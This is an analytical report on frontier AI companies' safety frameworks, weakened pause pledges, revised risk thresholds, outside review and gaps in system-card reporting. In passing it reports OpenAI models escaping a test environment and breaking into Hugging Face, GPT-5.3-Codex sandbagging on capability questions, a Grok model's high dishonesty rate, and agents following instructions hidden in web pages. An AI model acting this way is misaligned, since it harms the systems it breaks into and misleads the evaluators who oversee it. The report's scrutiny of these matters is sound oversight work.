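| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Releases a model only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk | In words | No audit |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chief AI Officer decides whether to require more safeguards or approve release | Test scores for cyberattacks, none disclosed for chemical and biological weapons | No audit |
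| xAI, August 2025 | No defined procedure | Numerical limits for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control | No audit |

Anthropic's pledge has changed the most. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes the original policy as committing the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

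Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the earlier commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

If Anthropic has built such a model and can't make a strong argument that it is safe, it has promised to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, it will delay until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither case applies when a careless competitor is close behind, so Anthropic has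 not promised to delay then, although that is when many people would most want a company to stop.

Uncertainty also favours continuing, because each promise depends on clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. In April 2026, it usefully clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

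OpenAI's framework also says the company may adjust its safeguards in light of risks that other companies' models already pose, provided that this does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the other companies'. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers nevertheless considered this clause a retreat. Reviewers also concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks and that Meta had weakened its own.

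xAI's framework had no firm promise to retreat from. It leaves open who decides on a release, and allows that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, in which signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The pledge included no exception for when competitors are careless. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them, so it may be able to comply formally by changing which risks it counts as intolerable.

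### How thresholds change

Anthropic's version history shows how often a company can revise such rules. Anthropic's (2026) list shows that it published four versions in the 29 months before version 3.0. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists versions 3.1 to 3.4 between 2 April and 8 July 2026. The August risk report, which contains sections on updated thresholds, followed all of these versions.

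Some revisions loosened the rules. Under the 2024 version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. It became a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its next security standard had to stop. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated the standard that month.

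Other revisions added to the rules. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two, one for models that could replace entry-level researchers and another for models that could dramatically speed up progress.

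Revisions are hardest to judge when the company calls them clarifications. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold for AI research at compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the rate of improvement and said that the substance of the policy had not significantly changed. The choice matters because a company could double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled the rate of progress. In METR's study, staff estimated a far larger gain in their own productivity than METR measured in the pace of progress. Anthropic's choice is still defensible, since the danger comes from faster progress.

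Version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could significantly help "threat actors", such as expert teams with moderate resources, to cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the danger more closely, but thezvi criticised it for narrowing the threshold to models that can replace scarce experts.

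The other companies' thresholds also leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it has no clear rule for which test results would show that a model could cause such harm. Google DeepMind has added a lower tier for significant but less than severe harm, and it defines neither tier numerically. xAI sets a much lower threshold of more than one hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage.

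xAI also set one of the few thresholds that outsiders can easily compare with a result. In August 2025 it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit. The result recalls the auditors' readings in Gujarat, but a single score can't show whether xAI did anything to get its model under the line.

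The number at least made the breach visible. It did not stop xAI from deciding, after the test, which models the rule covered.

A company can also avoid its own rules by treating a model as one it has already tested. Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. She may be right,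 but the timing alone does not prove it. Whichever model Deep Think used, more than doubling the score looks like a material increase in performance, and Google released the system before publishing any risk evaluation results for it.

### Who outside the company checks

Only Anthropic's framework provides for an outside review of whether the company followed its own policy. Anthropic promises to commission one about once a year, but the reviewer will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right officers approved a risk report on time without assessing whether its conclusion was sound.

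A fuller review is compulsory only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. The reviewers then receive a nearly complete text and may publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they reveal no confidential information. They may not have a financial interest in the company. These terms are much better than those a typical evaluator gets, but Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so it controls when the review becomes compulsory.

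Anthropic has gone further on external review than its rules require. In February 2026 it said that none of its models yet required external review but that it was running pilots, and METR reviewed part of that month's risk report. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews and to approve or reject reviewers. This makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer, though the trust is itself part of Anthropic's governance.

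At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board can reverse their decision. Outside auditors check the security of models rated High. OpenAI has no written duty to notify any external body if a model exceeds the risk the company considers acceptable. Google DeepMind may inform governments if a model reaches one of the company's critical levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to the public, but the company itself decides whether this has happened. Meta promises a report with each major release and will try to explain what it redacts. xAI intends to publish information that third parties can review, also with redactions.

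Outside review, where it is compulsory at all, mostly covers procedure and security. None of the five companies lets an outsider decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### "Moving the goalposts"

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the weakened pause promises as a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers mainly objected that each company now excuses itself by pointing to the others, which encourages all of them to lower their standards together. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns may have influenced the panel's grades, but anyone can confirm that Anthropic removed the unconditional promise by comparing the old and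 new versions of its policy.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. It argues that if one careful developer stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

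Anthropic (2026) reports that, under earlier versions of its safety framework, it expected to know when a model crossed a threshold and hoped this would persuade governments and other companies to act. In practice, the results were ambiguous. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

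The political climate had also become less favourable to regulation, and some safeguards needed at higher levels looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the think tank RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have technically kept its promise by writing easier definitions for the higher levels, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

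An earlier review had already shown that the policy was difficult to follow. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several shortfalls from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, left some standard techniques out of its tests, and could not show that one set of tests had the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. It then extended the deadline to six months and acknowledged in the new policy that it could not yet predict safety margins with confidence. The company often changed rules it had failed to meet, although its disclosure was unusually candid and a three-day delay matters little.

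Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the rewrite. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If admitting a dangerous capability means halting the business, a company has a strong reason to find that the capability is absent. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but in his view a weaker promise could lead to more accurate reports.

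Karnofsky's argument is plausible and testable. If the old rules discouraged admissions, Anthropic should now be more willing to say that a model has crossed a threshold. In September 2026 it still placed Claude Opus 5.5 below its threshold for novel weapons and did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. Those findings may be correct, but there is little sign so far of the greater candour we would expect if he is right. Crossing a threshold can also still burden a company with stricter safeguards, bad publicity and attention from regulators.

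In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its promise. Anthropic replies that it always described the policy as a living document, and that it changed the policy before it faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others went on. On that account, it did not violate the rule while it was in force. But a promise to stop is valuable only if it holds when stopping becomes difficult, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected that to happen. Competition was also foreseeable. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that a single company might be unable to meet the later requirements, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then, so it could have written that condition into the original promise.

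Anthropic also discloses more under the rewrite. It now promises a risk report every three to six months, and if it starts using a sufficiently risky model internally, it must publish a discussion of that model within 30 days of deciding the rules cover it. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of them, by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. The public therefore gets more information about the risks but a weaker assurance that Anthropic will stop if they become too great.

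Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at once on terms others can verify. No company has promised to pause first, and none of the proposals defines what would start or end a pause.

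### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A dispute in July 2026 tested one of the few remaining clear promises to halt. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two levels. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported on 25 July that several critics argued the models had reached the upper level, Critical.

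Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out an entirely new strategy for attacking a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal.

If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this promise would let OpenAI resume development once it had specified these measures, even if it had not yet put them all in place.

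The critics pointed to what the models had done. The founder of the Midas Project said the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several previously unknown flaws. He thought this was enough to meet the definition on a plain reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the unreleased model very much appeared to meet it, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this.

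The narrower reading rests on the phrase "of all severity levels". The Midas Project's founder conceded that the phrase might require the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker control over the core of a computer's operating system. It was unclear whether the models had used any such flaws. A break-in at one company also doesn't show that a model can break into many well-defended systems.

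These objections apply only to the first definition. Under the second, a single target is enough and the severity of the flaws is irrelevant. The open questions under the second definition are whether Hugging Face was well defended, whether the strategy was new, and how much direction the models had received. Based on what was public on 25 July, the critics had good grounds to demand an explanation but could not prove that either model was Critical.

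When Nolan asked whether the models met the definition, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report. The spokesperson did not explain how OpenAI interpreted the definition.

OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had applied the same test in July, the critics would have needed to show only that Critical was a real possibility.

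OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026, more than five weeks after the critics had made their case. That rating does not show whether the models in the July incident had already met the definition. OpenAI's promise to halt takes effect when a model becomes Critical, so its duty began in July at the latest if the critics were right, but only when a later model reached the threshold if the narrower reading was correct.

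OpenAI wrote the definition, holds most of the evidence and decides when a model meets the definition. Safety experts have also accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI responded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Gallagher observes that no independent body exists to settle such a disagreement before a model is released.

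## What system cards contain and leave out

Critics who dispute a developer's account of a model's dangers usually have to start from the system card, because it contains most of the public evidence. The card is useful to them only if the developer publishes it on time and describes its tests well enough for others to judge them.

### Late and missing cards

Three releases in 2025 drew public attention to the timing of system cards. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March but did not publish a card for it until 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August.

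Google said that the March version was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available, but within days anyone could use it free of charge. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model. One of its safety leads later added that the model did not surpass o3. This is a better argument, since a weaker model probably adds little danger, but the o3 card came out two days after GPT-4.1, so readers could not have made the comparison at launch. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see any results until the card came out.

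The table lists these cases alongside other main releases. For several of the 2026 models, it draws on Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns developers' cards into trading cards.

| Developer and model | Release | Public safety document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Research paper, no system card |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, later version on 27 June |
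| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Model card with the release, no technical report |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | System card the same day |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | System card the same day, about 120 pages |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | System card the same day, about 150 pages |
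| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | System card the same day |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Model card with the release |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K3 | July 2026 | On Free Systems' list |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | August 2026 | On Free Systems' list |
| xAI Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | On Free Systems' list |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | System card of more than 200 pages |
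| Meta Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | On Free Systems' list |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Card of about 28,000 words |

The long delays all date from the first eight months of 2025. This is some evidence that coverage of flagship models has since improved, though part of the improvement may come from the Californian and European laws. Whether coverage of lesser releases has improved is still unclear. Free Systems lists 28 models from nine developers, and GPT-4.1 is not among them. Nobody can calculate coverage from a list of cards, because the list omits releases that have no card.

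### Why length is a poor measure

Page counts support the view that the norm has strengthened. Anthropic's cards for its leading models grew from about 120 pages in May 2025 to more than 200 in September 2026. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) also had the overall impression that model reports had become more detailed over time, though they analysed only three.

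A system card can get longer for reasons that have little to do with openness. A more capable model can do more things, so the company has more to test but may disclose no more about each test than before. Much of the added text may also concern topics other than danger, since only about thirty pages of the Fable 5.1 card cover catastrophic risks.

System cards can include results that the developer itself doubts are useful. The GPT-5.3-Codex card begins its safety results with tests of how the model responds to requests for forbidden content in conversation. OpenAI writes in the same section that it does not believe these tests reflect real-world risk for a coding model. It includes them for consistency with its other cards. That is a fair reason, but the tests add length without telling readers much about this model.

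The most useful addition to a system card may be a single line. If a company reports that a model scored 60% on a test of laboratory skill, adding that experts score 40% helps readers more than ten pages of additional scores would.

### A checklist for dangerous-capability tests

Several research groups have tried to define what a useful report contains. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for one kind of test, benchmarks of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups:

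- Relevance: which danger the test bears on, which results would raise or rule out concern, and an example question with its answer.
- Construction and grading: how many questions there are, what form they take, and who or what marks the answers.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability.
- Performance: the scores, their margin of error and the number of runs.
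- Baseline: how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- Interpretation: what the company concludes, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

At most 23 criteria apply to a single test, because some are alternatives that depend on whether people or another model grade the answers. If a detail could help someone make a weapon, the standard also lets the company leave it out of the public report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's confirmation. Economic theory suggests a similar way to tell whether a company is withholding information because it needs to be secret or because it is embarrassing.

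Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled any disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

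The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report's best result was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's result was 5 of 19. A report that matched the best of the three on each criterion would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. Competitors had therefore already published much of the missing information, without apparent harm.

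No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described its elicitation methods, or stated concretely which results would have changed the company's conclusion. A company might withhold questions because one could reveal something dangerous or leak into a future model's training data, and it might withhold elicitation methods because they may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues answer that a company could publish one question with the sensitive words removed and show its full methods to an outsider in confidence. These reasons don't excuse the third omission, because a company can say what would change its mind without revealing anything about weapons, although it may dislike committing itself while the science is unsettled.

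The three reports were among the most detailed available, so the industry as a whole probably did worse. They also came out before the STREAM standard existed, so they cannot show whether companies have responded to it. All three scorers had helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments. STREAM measures only how well a company reports a test, which means a bad test can still score well if it is fully documented.

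### Social effects

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how the reports accompanying 186 model releases between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025 covered seven subjects besides weapons: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 for a subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results without much explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results in context.

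The researchers conclude that reporting has declined, most of all on environmental costs and bias. Weighting their quarterly averages by the number of models gives these yearly figures:

| Year | Models | All seven subjects | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
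| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Environmental reporting clearly fell. The overall trend is less certain, because the average dropped to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 0.66 in the third, its highest since early 2024. Each quarter of that period included between 11 and 22 models, so the average depends a good deal on which companies released models. The sample also grew, and newcomers may have lowered the average, as they did in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

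Comparing a company's reporting over time avoids this difficulty. Meta reported in detail on bias in its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

They also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that firms keep quiet about the environment because the subject has become sensitive and they don't want to look bad. Another said that their company played down bias in the current political climate, and that tests for it are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten anonymous interviews are limited evidence about a whole industry, but these admissions go against the speakers' interests and are consistent with the figures. Companies knew how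 to report their energy use in 2022, so they cannot have stopped mainly because they lacked a method.

Labour is the most neglected subject. Only 15 of the 186 reports, about 8%, mentioned the people who label data or moderate content. Outsiders can do little to fill that gap because only the developer knows whom it employed and on what terms.

In the study, developers' own reports, including some published after release, averaged 0.77 for detail, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Independent researchers probably do describe their tests more fully, but this gap exaggerates the difference. The researchers found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of the seven subjects, so almost every paper in the sample had something to report on at least one of them, whereas developers scored zero for each subject they left out.

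The results by company also show that length is a poor guide to content. In this study Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic publishes some of the longest cards in the industry but scored zero on both environmental impact and labour. A company's openness can vary widely by subject. Google had the highest average of the four but the weakest of the three reports on chemical and biological tests.

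### Results that readers cannot compare

Readers may be unable to compare a company's model with others even if the company runs many safety tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* checked which public benchmarks the developers of seven well-known models had reported. Nine of the benchmarks measured general capability, and another nine measured what the report calls responsible AI, which includes fairness, factual accuracy and resistance to misuse.

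Developers had reported 36 of 63 possible capability results but only five of 63 possible responsible AI results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral 3 Large. Developers had reported no responsible AI results for Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Grok 4.1.

This count is weak evidence of how much testing took place. As Stanford HAI acknowledges, developers test their models internally, and a company can report its own security tests at length and still score zero on this list. Some of the benchmarks are also old enough that a developer might reasonably have stopped using them, and fairness is hard to reduce to a universal score. But the same companies have agreed on a shared set of capability benchmarks. They have less to gain from a shared safety test because one of them would rank last.

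Even when two companies use the same benchmark, readers need to know how each ran it to compare the results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, published by developers and others. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and developers none. The records were largely collected automatically, which may miss settings that a company describes in prose, so actual reporting could be somewhat better.

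In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a score for a given model on a given benchmark.

Small models can get even less attention. Dhar and colleagues had no safety test to enter in their reporting template for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. For OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, another small open model, they had one safety score but could not say which metric it used.

### When the product is more than the model

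System cards usually describe a model, but many customers now use agents, products in which a model takes a series of actions using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. An agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting files or following instructions hidden in a web page. Its safety depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as the model, so tests of the model alone may miss these risks.

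*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) recorded what was public about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 facts it covered for each agent concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which made 240 entries in total. It found no public information for 135 of them. The missing share was 66% for agents that businesses use to automate their work, 60% for agents that operate a browser, and 44% for chat products.

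Only four of the 30 agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Elsewhere the paper counts only two.) The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while products from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one.

As in the study of the White House commitments, a blank means only that the researchers found nothing public. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Many agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their makers may assume that the model's card covers the subject. The card often can't, because the company that tested the model did not know which tools others would connect to it. As more people use AI through agents,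 a growing share of use could fall outside any card, even if a developer publishes one for every model.

### Reading one result

One test illustrates the practical effect of these omissions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has written virology questions in which a model must work out why a laboratory experiment went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used versions of them. The table compares OpenAI's February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex with two of the three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues scored.

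| What a reader needs | GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the questions | 350 multiple-choice questions, version not stated in the text | Must select every correct answer | Must select one correct answer |
| An example question | No | No | No |
| How testers drew out the capability | Refusal rate below 4%, no prompts or number of attempts | Not in full | Not in full |
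| How experts scored | Yes, a median of 22.1% | Yes | No |
| Margin of error | None in the text | None labelled | Yes |
| Result that would change the decision | None for this test | A threshold for the test, but not how it combines with others | No concrete statement |

The difference in the first row is important because selecting every correct answer is much harder than selecting one, and SecureBio collected its expert scores on the harder version. The o3 card used the easier version, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, suggesting no improvement. When SecureBio later ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the card, but someone who read only the card would have missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

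OpenAI reports in the 2026 card that all the models it tested exceed the experts' 22.1%. The card does not make clear which version of the test the models answered. If it was the easier one, the comparison overstates their performance relative to the experts. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its abilities were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six chemical and biological results, the model was ahead on three and plausibly level on the rest, although in virology the model took an easier test than the experts.

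Test scores may also understate what a model can do. OpenAI says that it counts a refusal as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that it does not underestimate a model that declines to answer. But a model may also answer badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Later in the same card, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about capabilities, including in biology and chemistry. The biology section does not mention that its scores might be too low for this reason.

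The last row of the table is the weakest for all three companies. OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High in biology, so no virology score could have raised GPT-5.3-Codex to that level. Only a score that pointed to Critical could have changed the decision, and OpenAI doesn't state in the biology section what that score would be. OpenAI documents another test in the same section, TroubleshootingBench, much better. It explains that scientists wrote three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures, that 12 experts with doctorates took the test, and that the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, serves as an indicative threshold.

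The results did change the decision in cybersecurity, where GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High. In the Cyber Range, one of the three tests behind that decision, models try to break into simulated networks. OpenAI describes each of the 15 scenarios and shows which ones each of four models solved. GPT-5.3-Codex had 16 attempts at each scenario and needed one success to pass. It solved 12 scenarios, or 80%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

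The company printed the full table, so readers can check its arithmetic and its text. Its 47% score for GPT-5.2 Thinking is seven passes out of 15 scenarios, but the table has no result for that model on four of them. It passed 64% of the other 11. According to the text, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a scenario called Leaked Token, but in the table the model that solved it is GPT-5.2-Codex. These slips do not affect the conclusion about the new model, but readers could not have found them if the card had given only the combined scores.

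OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all the thresholds, but its system card does not state what they were. According to the card, GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications. The older model scored 87% on that test and the new one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference amounts to about three attempts out of 102. If the consistency threshold was a score on this test, it lay between 87% and 90%, and chance could have determined whether a model passed. OpenAI took the cautious option, but a company that wanted to avoid stricter safeguards could use an unpublished threshold just as easily, and its card would look much the same.

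## What outsiders can check and what their checks found

A reader can find an arithmetic error in a system card using only the card, but checking most claims requires more access. In 2026, outsiders' access ranged from using a public interface to working in a company's offices.

### Two scores for one model

OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and claimed on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, ran its own test of the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the 99.9% score but also reports a best score of 62.7% on a different set-up.

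Both figures are correct, but they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model retains from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

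ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's memory features on, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra scored 34 points higher with the features on and no reasoning effort than with them off and maximum effort.

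The 99.9% score is a fair description of what a customer could get out of Astra on these games, because any developer can use the features behind the adapter. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, because ARC Prize built the Standard harness to give them all the same set-up.

OpenAI's table mixed scores from the two harnesses. It put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Astra ran on its own harness, which "changes two settings", but doesn't mention that the other models' scores came from a different one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold improvement.

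OpenAI knew how much the settings mattered, because five weeks before the launch it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about the effect of the same kind of harness on Sol. With consistent settings, the table would have shown the old model well above 7.8%. The comparison with Anthropic's model has the same problem. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

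OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. OpenAI does not explain on the launch page that this baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, or that ARC Prize measured Astra against it on the Provider Adapter harness. It also leaves out ARC Prize's statements that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and that its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

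Every number in this episode was accurate, and OpenAI disclosed its harness, though only in a footnote. The problem was its comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. The Next Web admits that it missed this too and repeated the comparison in its launch coverage without the caveat.

Resolving this also took a well-funded outsider. ARC Prize's twelve runs cost about $360,000 in total, more than most university groups could spend on checking one claim on a launch page.

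### What else reruns can and cannot settle

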